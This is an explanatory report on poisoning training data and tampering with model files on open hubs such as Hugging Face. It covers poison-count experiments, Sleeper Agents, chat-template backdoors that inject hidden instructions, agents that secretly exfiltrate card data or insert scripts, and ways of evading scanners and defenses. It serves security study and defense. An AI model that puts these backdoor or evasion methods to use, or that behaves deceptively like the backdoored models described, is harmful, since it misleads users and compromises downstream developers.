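# Data Poisoning and Red-Team Submissions in Open AI Repositories

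## How outside contributions reach an AI model

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the poisoner wants. The crude form is vandalism, such as filling a dataset with wrong labels. The subtler form plants a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a whole context.

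The risk exists because most AI developers build on models and data that strangers have published on open repositories, or hubs. These are public sites where anyone with an account can upload models, datasets or code for others to download. Hugging Face runs the largest hub for models and datasets, and GitHub serves a similar purpose for software. Any user can also upload a poisoned file. Some who do so are researchers testing whether anybody would notice. They call this red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses and have them fixed, but people who download the file may see it as interference with their work.

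### What a hub holds

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* reports more than 3 million models and 1 million datasets. In 2025 there were a little over 2 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Hugging Face (2026). Each model or dataset is stored in its own repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change, along with a descriptive page called a model card or dataset card.

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. Pretraining, the first and very large training run on general text, costs so much that only a few organizations do it. Others download pretrained weights and fine-tune them, running a later, smaller round of training to shape the model's behavior for a purpose. Many then publish the result, and the next person starts from that. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*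 (2025) traced the origins of 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them descended from 161 base models. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 descendants on the Hub by August 2026, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research.

About half of the models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Most uploads, poisoned or not, therefore reach very few people. But a poisoned page can get into pretraining data without being popular, because developers collect that text in bulk. Experimenters have planted a backdoor with as few as 250 documents.

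### One dataset, from upload to app

Suppose a volunteer uploads 40,000 question-and-answer pairs about illness in farm animals. In 300 of them, the question mentions one brand of mineral feed and the answer dismisses the symptoms. The rest are sound. The brand name is the trigger, and the volunteer, who sells the feed, wants a model that never blames it.

The first possible check comes at upload. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site runs a malware scanner on every file each time someone saves a change. The scanner looks for harmful programs, and a text file with 300 bad answers contains none. Staff can step in later, once someone notices the problem. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, describes a case-by-case process that begins when users flag a repository and can end with Hugging Face disabling access to it.

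Next, a developer at a small firm finds the dataset and loads it with one line of code. She could read 100 random rows beforehand, but there is about a 47% chance (0.9925^100) that she would see none of the 300, and any she did see would look like merely mediocre answers. She could also look up the uploader's history and record which version of the dataset she downloaded.

She fine-tunes a model on nine-tenths of the rows and tests it on the rest. The model does very well, even on the thirty or so poisoned test rows, because the answer key for those rows contains the poisoned answers. A test set from another source would also fail to reveal the problem, unless it happened to include the brand name.

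Then she publishes her model. The model card can include metadata naming the base model and the training dataset, but she doesn't have to fill in these fields. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) used them to connect 3,988 language models with 708 datasets. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. The publishers blamed time pressure and technical complexity for gaps in their documentation.

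Independent developers have become important intermediaries in the distribution of AI models. By Hugging Face's count, their share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of them quantize and redistribute other people's models. Quantizing a model means storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on ordinary computers.

Finally, a software company builds a farm-advice app on the hobbyist's version. Its engineers may find a high download count reassuring, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes such counts as an informal sign of safety. The survey suggests that users give more weight to documentation, even though the uploader writes it: 37.5% called documentation critical when choosing a model, compared with 13.9% for download figures.

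The engineers could also trace the model back through the hobbyist and the developer to the dataset. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 31.4% of users looked further back than a model's immediate parent. The researchers got 145 responses to about 2,500 invitations, and the people who responded probably care more than most about where models come from, so the true share may well be lower.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 Hub models that a security database had flagged and searched for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that refer to such models. None of the patterns included a check of provenance, meaning a verifiable record of who made a file and whether it has changed since. The analysis would miss a company that vets models before their names reach its code, so the finding is good evidence of what programmers write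 but weaker evidence of what firms do.

The app goes on sale. A farmer asks about a sick cow, mentions the feed, and reads that there is nothing to worry about. Nobody between the volunteer and the farmer did anything unusual. It would not help if the volunteer now deleted the dataset, because the bad answers have already shaped the weights, and several people have copies of the weights. A similar problem arose on a large scale with LAION-5B, the five-billion-sample dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that by then nobody could list all the image generators derived from it.

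### Four things a contributor can tamper with

The feed seller tampered with training data. A contributor can also alter a model's weights, the code that runs when someone opens a file, or the settings that ship with a model. Who gets hurt depends on which of these the contributor alters.

A contributor who poisons a dataset never touches the model, and has to wait for somebody to train on the data, mixed with other material in unknown proportions. The victims are the people who use the resulting model and the developer whose name is on it. Fogel and colleagues class poisoning as an attack that requires access to the training pipeline. That access is hard to get when a company trains only on its own records, but easy on a hub, where developers download the data themselves.

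An attacker who alters the weights directly does not have to wait for someone else to train on poisoned data. The attacker trains or edits the model, tests it until the backdoor works, and uploads it. Nobody can find the backdoor by reading the file. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish scripts and settings, whose behavior people can work out from the contents, from trained weights, whose behavior they cannot. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, confirms that a downloaded copy matches the one the publisher posted, but it does not show how the publisher trained the model. An outsider cannot check the training by repeating it and comparing the results, because two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. The harm falls on the model's users and potentially on users of anything derived from it, including models made by merging it with others.

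Code that runs when a model file is loaded can harm whoever loads it. Pickle, the default format for weights in the widely used PyTorch library, can carry instructions that the computer executes during loading. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns about this and recommends loading models only from trusted people and organizations. A load-time attack requires no machine learning and works just as well if the weights are useless. It can steal a developer's passwords before the model produces any output. Some loading functions also have an option that lets code from the model's repository run, and Nguyen and colleagues found developers enabling it in the same line that names a flagged model. Defenders have the advantage of being able to read and search code. They can also avoid the pickle problem by using safetensors, a format that stores only the numbers.

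Settings are the least obvious target. A language model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that runs at every reply and turns the conversation into the format the model learned in training. Fogel and colleagues showed that someone who edits the template can insert hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appears. The weights stay identical to the original, so comparing their hashes would not reveal the change. Anyone who opened the template could see the edit, but most users think of the template as formatting and never look. The hobbyist in the farm example is well placed to make such an edit, since model developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the compact versions to the community. The victims are the app's users and the company that runs it.

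In all four cases the attacker needs only an ordinary account. Someone who broke into the hub itself might be able to change files under a trusted name, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face made that worry more concrete.

### Where the idea came from

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea that a downloaded model could carry a backdoor in *BadNets*. They took a standard network for recognizing handwritten digits and added to its training set copies of some images with a small bright mark in one corner and a false label. The retrained network's error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the original network's, but it gave the false label to more than 99% of marked digits. It would have passed ordinary validation, which measures accuracy on clean examples.

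They then did the same with American traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model does what the attacker intended. Across three stickers, the network read between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

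The last experiment in "BadNets" matters most for hubs because it tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. The researchers retrained the final layers of a backdoored network, originally trained on American traffic signs, on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting downloader might.

| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Built from an honest model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
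| Built from the backdoored model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Built from the backdoored model, backdoor amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived in a weakened form. The 25% drop in the paper's summary comes from the amplified version, which is also somewhat less accurate on clean signs, so the downloader is more likely to reject it. Retraining only the final layers is a mild test because it leaves most of the attacker's weights in place.

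Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained image models, with 39 available. One model, which had 49 stars and 24 comments, did not match its published hash, and none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers guessed that the owner had updated the file and forgotten the hash, which is probably right, but a malicious swap would have caused the same mismatch. Another 22 entries listed no hash.

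### Declared or undeclared, contained or live

A poisoned or vulnerable file can be declared, with a clear label explaining what it is, or undeclared, so that it passes for an ordinary contribution. Tests that use such files can be contained or live. In a contained test, researchers work on private copies that no outsider can download or train on. In a live test, they put the file on a public system whose users have not agreed to the test. The two distinctions are independent. For example, a company that adds bad rows to a private copy of its own data without warning its reviewers is running an undeclared, contained test.

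Antivirus engineers have long used declared samples. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) offers a 68-byte program that only prints a line of text, but that most antivirus products treat as a virus by agreement. Anyone can use it to check that a scanner is switched on. EICAR thinks work with real viruses belongs in a secure laboratory. It compares using them in the real world to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector, which would give meaningful results but at an unacceptable risk.

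A Hugging Face employee with the username mcpotato has posted a few tiny files for scanners to find in the repository *42-eicar-street*. The Hugging Face Hub marks three of them as unsafe, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page refers readers to the repository to see a scanner at work.

Backdoored models serve a similar purpose in detection research, where developers need models whose backdoors are already known to test their detectors. TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, built such models, shared datasets with outside researchers and ran a public leaderboard. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they had hoped for more outside participation, though researchers in many countries used the data. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language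 Models* (2026) adds a set of backdoored versions of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, trained to classify the sentiment of text.

Programs that collect models can miss a warning written on a model's page. *CSV trigger backdoor MFV PoC* is a public Hub repository with two copies of a tiny classifier, one of which gives a different answer for a single chosen input. The page describes it as benign research for a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws, but anyone can download it. The page's metadata block is empty, so a program that gathers models by their metadata would find no warning there. Labels can fail in research too. The flagged model that Nguyen and colleagues found most often on GitHub, with 976 references in 350 repositories, was a Hugging Face test file that developers mostly use in automated software checks.

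EICAR's solution is hard to apply to poisoned data. Its test file confirms little more than that a scanner is running, because the scanner's makers know the file in advance. To learn whether a developer would notice 300 bad answers about mineral feed, someone has to give them to her without labeling them as such. A researcher could arrange that privately with the developer's employer. Uploading the dataset to a public hub and waiting would be more realistic, but it would also expose farmers who never agreed to take part.

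## Laboratory experiments with poisoned training data

Most evidence about poisoned training data comes from contained experiments, in which researchers can vary the amount of poisoned data. Many of these experiments measure how much it takes to create a backdoor. This amount matters for open repositories because one person with an ordinary account can easily contribute a few hundred documents but would struggle to contribute a hundred thousand.

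### The earlier assumption

Researchers who poisoned pretraining data used to state the amount of poison as a percentage of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by controlling 0.1% of the text. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage means more poison as models grow. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) should train on about 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 novels.

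Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that attackers might still be able to poison that much data. They estimated that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. Still, if the success of an attack depended on the percentage of poisoned data, poisoning would get harder as models grew.

The 2024 experiment could not test that assumption. Every model, whatever its size, trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was always the same number of documents.

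### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned documents and the amount of training data separately. They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

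The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a short made-up keyword appeared in the input. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the keyword and several hundred random tokens, so a model trained to predict such documents would learn that gibberish follows the keyword. The researchers chose this backdoor because they could measure it at any point during pretraining. Most harmful behaviors, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

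To measure success, the researchers took 300 pieces of text that the models had not trained on and had each model continue them, once with the keyword at the end and once without. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model assigns the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

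The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. With 250, the keyword raised perplexity by more than 200 in all the models, while text written without it stayed normal.

The smallest and largest models were trained on the same amount of poison but very different amounts of clean text. Souly and colleagues put the average poisoned document at 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The table also shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the tokens.

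| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

(The smallest training set in the experiment, 6 billion tokens, belonged to the 600-million model's half-length run. There the poisoned share was 0.007%.)

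The smallest model learned the backdoor latest and least well, although its data contained about 22 times as much poison per clean token as the largest model's. If the share of poison were decisive, it should have learned the backdoor best. In the charts Anthropic published with its own account of the experiment, 250 poisoned documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and that of the other three by 400 or more.

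The charts also suggest that 100 documents were too few because those runs ended at about the point where learning would have started. In the runs with 500 documents, perplexity began to climb after 20% to 25% of training, when the models had trained on 100 to 125 of them. In the runs with 250, perplexity began to climb in the three larger models at around 45% to 60% of training, after some 110 to 150 documents, and in the smallest model after about 190.

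### Why the count seems to matter more than the share

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly after each batch of text to make that text more predictable. A clean document that never mentions the keyword contains no information about what should follow it, so the model can train on billions of such documents without learning anything that contradicts the 250 poisoned ones.

Readers of the paper debated the result on Hacker News, a technology forum. LudwigNagasena found it unsurprising because even the biggest models need only 100 to 200 good examples for fine-tuning. Another commenter objected that fine-tuning uses only those examples, whereas Souly and colleagues had mixed their poisoned examples into a large amount of other text. A third, wongarsu, replied that none of the other text contained the trigger phrase, so the poisoned examples alone determined how the model responded to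 it.

This explanation implies that the rule should weaken when the trigger is common in clean data. If thousands of honest posts also mentioned the brand name that the feed seller used as a trigger, and some blamed the brand for sick cows, those posts would counteract the poisoned rows, and the ratio of poisoned rows to clean ones would start to matter. Souly and colleagues did not test this; their triggers were the made-up keyword and, in other experiments, three pseudo-Latin words that nobody would type by accident.

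Model size could also play a part. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and the researchers cite work by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, who found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. This might offset the extra clean text. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual text without changing their size, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

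How the poison is spread out makes some difference too. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints, or saved copies, from many stages of training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success rate depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. But when the researchers packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them. They suspect that a model must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times. If so, 250 documents scattered through a huge dataset are close to ideal for an attacker, because nearly every one falls into a different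 batch.

The experiments support the claim that the number of poisoned samples needed hardly grows with the dataset, but the figure of 250 applies to one backdoor and one way of mixing the data. In another Pythia experiment, the researchers took checkpoints that had already seen 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text and trained each one only on poisoned batches. All three learned the German backdoor after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had seen. Four batches of 1,024 samples come to about 4,100 samples, far more than 250.

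### Poison in fine-tuning data

Poisoned data on a public hub can reach fine-tuning more directly than pretraining, because developers pick fine-tuning datasets by name and load them whole. Alexander Wan and colleagues studied this route in their 2023 paper *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses, and public contributors had helped write some of the datasets. Wan and colleagues showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make T5, a Google language model, treat a word or phrase of the attacker's choice as negative.

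Souly and colleagues tested whether clean examples would dilute such an attack. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request, in which case it should comply. Every training set contained harmless examples, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. As they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

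They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. For the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. Ninety rows are 9% of the smallest dataset, which a careful reader might notice, but only 0.09% of the largest.

The researchers also fitted formulas to these results. With n rows in the dataset and β poisoned ones, the formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo is

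attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

Clean data affects the result through n, which has far less influence than β because β is in an exponent of an exponent. By this formula, an attacker facing 100 times as much clean data needs about five more poisoned rows to reach the same success rate. The formula is more useful for showing the general relationship than for predicting exact values. With the constants rounded as published, it predicts an 80% success rate at between 32 and 37 poisoned rows, well below what the researchers measured. They also warn that many different formulas would fit the same data.

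Based on these figures, the feed seller's 300 rows would be more than enough, and adding another 400,000 clean rows would not cancel their effect as long as few of those rows mentioned the brand. The developer would probably make the poison more effective by shuffling the data, since poison worked best when the researchers spread it evenly through the training run.

The most important factor outside an uploader's control may be the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each update. An uploader has to guess which setting others will use. When the researchers lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90.

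Ordinary tests would have revealed little. One Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and with none when it was absent. On an easy set of school science questions it scored 75%, against 95% for the original model, but a model fine-tuned on the same amount of unpoisoned data scored only 50%. The researchers attribute part of the loss in both to training data that contained no multiple-choice questions. They tested only one poisoned model this way, on 100 questions per benchmark, so the exact scores mean little. Still, a developer who expects fine-tuning to reduce accuracy would have no reason to suspect poison from such a drop.

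### Backdoors that do real damage

An attacker would gain more from a model that writes working code with a security flaw than from one that writes nonsense, which users can notice. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model produce vulnerable code or bypass its safety guardrails than to make it produce gibberish. The Llama experiment covers bypassing guardrails, though at the fine-tuning stage.

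In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. According to Digital Trends, she started with a harmless change, training the model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when the user had told it not to. That worked with little resistance, so she tried a backdoor. After ten poisoned training examples, the model reliably wrote code vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The experiment took about an hour and cost less than $100. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones, which agrees with Bowen's result.

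Ten examples are far fewer than the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed, but the two numbers are hard to compare. Paxton-Fear ran the fine-tuning herself, so she could choose the model, the settings and the rest of the training data, none of which the feed seller controls. Her test is good evidence that someone can easily make and upload a harmful model, but much weaker evidence that ten bad rows in a public dataset would corrupt the models of people who download it.

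A harmful backdoor could do even more damage in a coding agent, because an agent can run commands as well as write code and so can cause harm before any programmer has reviewed the output. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution.

Backdooring a model with simple fine-tuning, however, often changes its behavior even when the trigger is absent. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments on backdoored models, some trained to stop refusing requests and others to express a chosen sentiment. Their accuracy on three common benchmarks was nearly the same as that of models fine-tuned on clean data, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, differed by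 anything from −7.5 to +10 points. A defender who had a clean version for comparison might notice this, but someone who has downloaded a stranger's model usually doesn't have one.

### What later training removes

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and people who download it may fine-tune it again. Any of this fine-tuning could weaken a backdoor or leave it intact.

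More pretraining on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five poisoned batches, then completed its original training schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and the backdoor still worked some of the time at the end. The model also got better at ignoring phrases that resembled the trigger, which helps the attacker because fewer people will set off the backdoor by accident. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoning reduced the attack success rate on Llama to nearly zero.

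Training aimed at the bad behavior works much faster. To imitate safety training, the researchers took models that switched to German when the trigger appeared and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples cut the attack success rate sharply, and 100 brought it below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero.

That result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behavior they wanted to remove. Real safety training includes many harmful requests followed by refusals, so it would probably weaken a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. But such training is unlikely to include questions about one brand of mineral feed.

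Earlier experiments fit this reading fairly well. In the 2024 experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, safety training mostly removed the backdoors that unlocked harmful answers. The backdoors that produced gibberish survived two common kinds of safety training, one using example answers and the other using pairs of better and worse answers. Neither kind has much to do with a stray keyword, so perhaps neither disturbed the association between the keyword and the gibberish.

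*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, also suggests that model size matters. They fine-tuned Claude models to carry two kinds of backdoor, then gave them standard safety training. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Training on example answers removed backdoors better than the other methods did, especially in smaller models. Souly and colleagues succeeded with this method on fairly small models, or on backdoors they had added by fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to a large model poisoned during pretraining, a question they regard as open.

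A backdoor can also survive a customer's fine-tuning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, studied a scenario in which a company publishes an open model with a backdoor in it. A customer downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers the result as a service. The researchers showed that the publisher can later recover some of that private data using only requests to the service. They tested four popular open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues had earlier found that a backdoor in their traffic-sign network survived milder retraining.

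### From the laboratory to a real dataset

In all these experiments the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to rely on other people to include it. For pretraining, a developer's collection program has to find the documents, which then have to get past filters that discard duplicates and low-quality text. Such filters can easily reject a page that turns into random characters halfway down. False statements in fluent prose would be much harder to reject, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents of that sort are enough.

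Anthropic argues that a low document count helps attackers less than it seems to, because getting data included was always their main difficulty. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. However, one long page may not have the same effect as 250 short ones if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, a model needs many separate updates. Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed poisoned text to AI companies' crawlers, cites the 250-document result, but that result does not show how many of the campaign's pages any developer has kept.

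Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. But the poisoned text is hard to find because there is so little of it. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest training set in the experiment holds about 260 million documents. Reading 10,000 of them at random would give about a 1% chance of seeing a single poisoned one, so inspection helps only if the defender has some idea of what to search for.

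Leading models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters. Between 600 million and 13 billion, there is no sign that the number of poisoned examples required rises, but Anthropic says it is unclear how far this trend continues. Extrapolating the trend seems reasonable for a rare trigger, since the argument about clean text that never mentions the trigger does not depend on model size. For more complicated behavior, such as an agent that acts maliciously only in certain situations, Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number required grows with the behavior's complexity.

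Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, because Semgrep also believes that nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in a finished model. Fine-tuning in practice is closer to the laboratory experiments. The developer in the farm example chose the dataset herself and trained on nine-tenths of its rows, so her own reading of the data was the only safeguard between the volunteer and her model.

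## Laboratory experiments with altered model files

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model and publish it, without changing anyone else's training data. In 2026 researchers tried this by altering model weights, small files of add-on weights, chat templates, and the code around a model.

### Hidden instructions in a chat template

Before every reply, the chat template turns the conversation into one long string, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which from the company running the app. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language whose conditions and loops let them handle different cases, such as conversations with and without tools. A condition can also check whether the user's message contains a certain phrase and, if it does, add a sentence that the user never sees.

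Fogel and colleagues put the added sentence at the start of the system prompt, the part of the string that normally holds the company's own instructions. The models usually followed it because developers train them to give the system prompt priority. The edit added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds. Without the trigger phrase, the edited template produced the same string as the original, so a tester who never used the phrase would see no difference.

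The researchers worked with GGUF, a format that stores a quantized model's weights, settings and template in one file. In April 2026 they counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on the Hugging Face Hub.

The tests covered 18 open models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the edited template, and with or without the trigger, a polite request for precision. The hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers. With the edited template and the trigger together, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Under the other conditions, it changed by less than two percentage points on average. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest.

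| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with edited template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 89.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 93.8% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |

In these families the larger models did worse under attack, probably because they follow instructions better. Fogel and colleagues found that the attack worked better on models that follow instructions more faithfully, though they did not show that one causes the other. The small Qwen 3 model was the most resistant.

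A second test used a hidden instruction to include a particular web address when the user asked for references. On average, the models included the address 90% of the time when it was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it under the other conditions.

An altered template can do more harm when the model controls tools. The researchers put one into a model running Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. The trigger was wording that appears on any card payment form, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the checkout of a mock shop, the agent sent invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. The researchers also altered a model for OpenHands, a coding agent.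 When given an ordinary request to get an app ready for release, the model added an outside script to the web pages it was writing, without telling the developer.

Larger tests gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the attack success rate was 69% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 61% for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only 19% for Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, so a different setup might have produced a higher rate.

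Existing defenses against prompt injection barely helped. They are designed for attacks that hide instructions in the web pages or emails an agent reads, but the template adds its sentence to the company's own instructions. On a second benchmark, one defense cut the rate for the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

### Uploading the poisoned templates

Fogel and colleagues did nearly all of this on their own machines, but they also uploaded poisoned GGUF files to the Hugging Face Hub to test whether its scanners would detect them. (The paper describes several models in one part and a single model in another.) The scans finished without a warning, and the researchers then removed the files. The web addresses in the files led only to servers the researchers controlled, and the researchers did not attack real users.

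The result is not surprising, because the scanners look for harmful programs and unsafe file loading, and the template contained only ordinary text handling. The account of the upload shows that a poisoned template can get past the scanners, but it gives no download figures, so it does not show that anyone would choose the template.

The researchers had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided that it was not a vulnerability in its system, though it said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes an app for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

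### Harm split between two files

A careful reader who opens a template can find the extra lines. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tried to make such changes harder to find by splitting them between two files. Many apps pair a model with a wrapper, code that prepares the prompt and tidies up the answer, and a metadata file that holds the wrapper's settings. The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper and put matching cryptographic fingerprints in the metadata. After each answer, the wrapper checked the fingerprints and changed the answer only if both matched. Someone who looked only at the metadata would see meaningless strings.

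This did not involve the model, so the method also worked with closed models that the researchers could reach only over the internet. They tested 15 models. On the five they examined most closely, the change was visible in 91% to 100% of cases, and in 68% to 82% after they applied any one of four defenses. The check always worked as designed, and where the change did not appear, formatting or a filter had removed it. Accuracy on six standard benchmarks shifted by less than two percentage points.

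The change was a harmless banner added to the answer. Filters might have more trouble with a change that looked like part of the answer.

Another weakness of the attack is that one of the fingerprints depends on a secret key that neither file contains and that somebody must supply on the machine where the app runs. An attacker who can do that already has some control over the machine and may not need this attack. A developer who reads the whole wrapper could also see that it sometimes changes answers, even without working out when. The researchers note that a digital signature covering the wrapper and metadata as well as the weights would block the attack.

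### Editing the weights directly

Gu and colleagues planted their 2017 backdoor by retraining a network on poisoned images. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) edited the weights of finished models without a poisoned dataset. The attacker picks a trigger and the output that should follow it. A program then repeatedly calculates and applies small weight changes that make that output more likely, until the output appears.

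The method worked best on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters. After 300 rounds, which took about five and a half minutes, the trigger produced the chosen output, a single short word. The altered model differed from the original in 6,092 weights, about 0.0002% of the total.

To measure the effect on normal behavior, Tanveer ran eight fixed prompts through the original and edited models. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the original model's probabilities are p and the edited model's are q, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

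KL = Σ p ln(p/q),

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. For a sense of scale, Tanveer fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, on the same data with different random seeds, and the KL divergence between them was 0.057.

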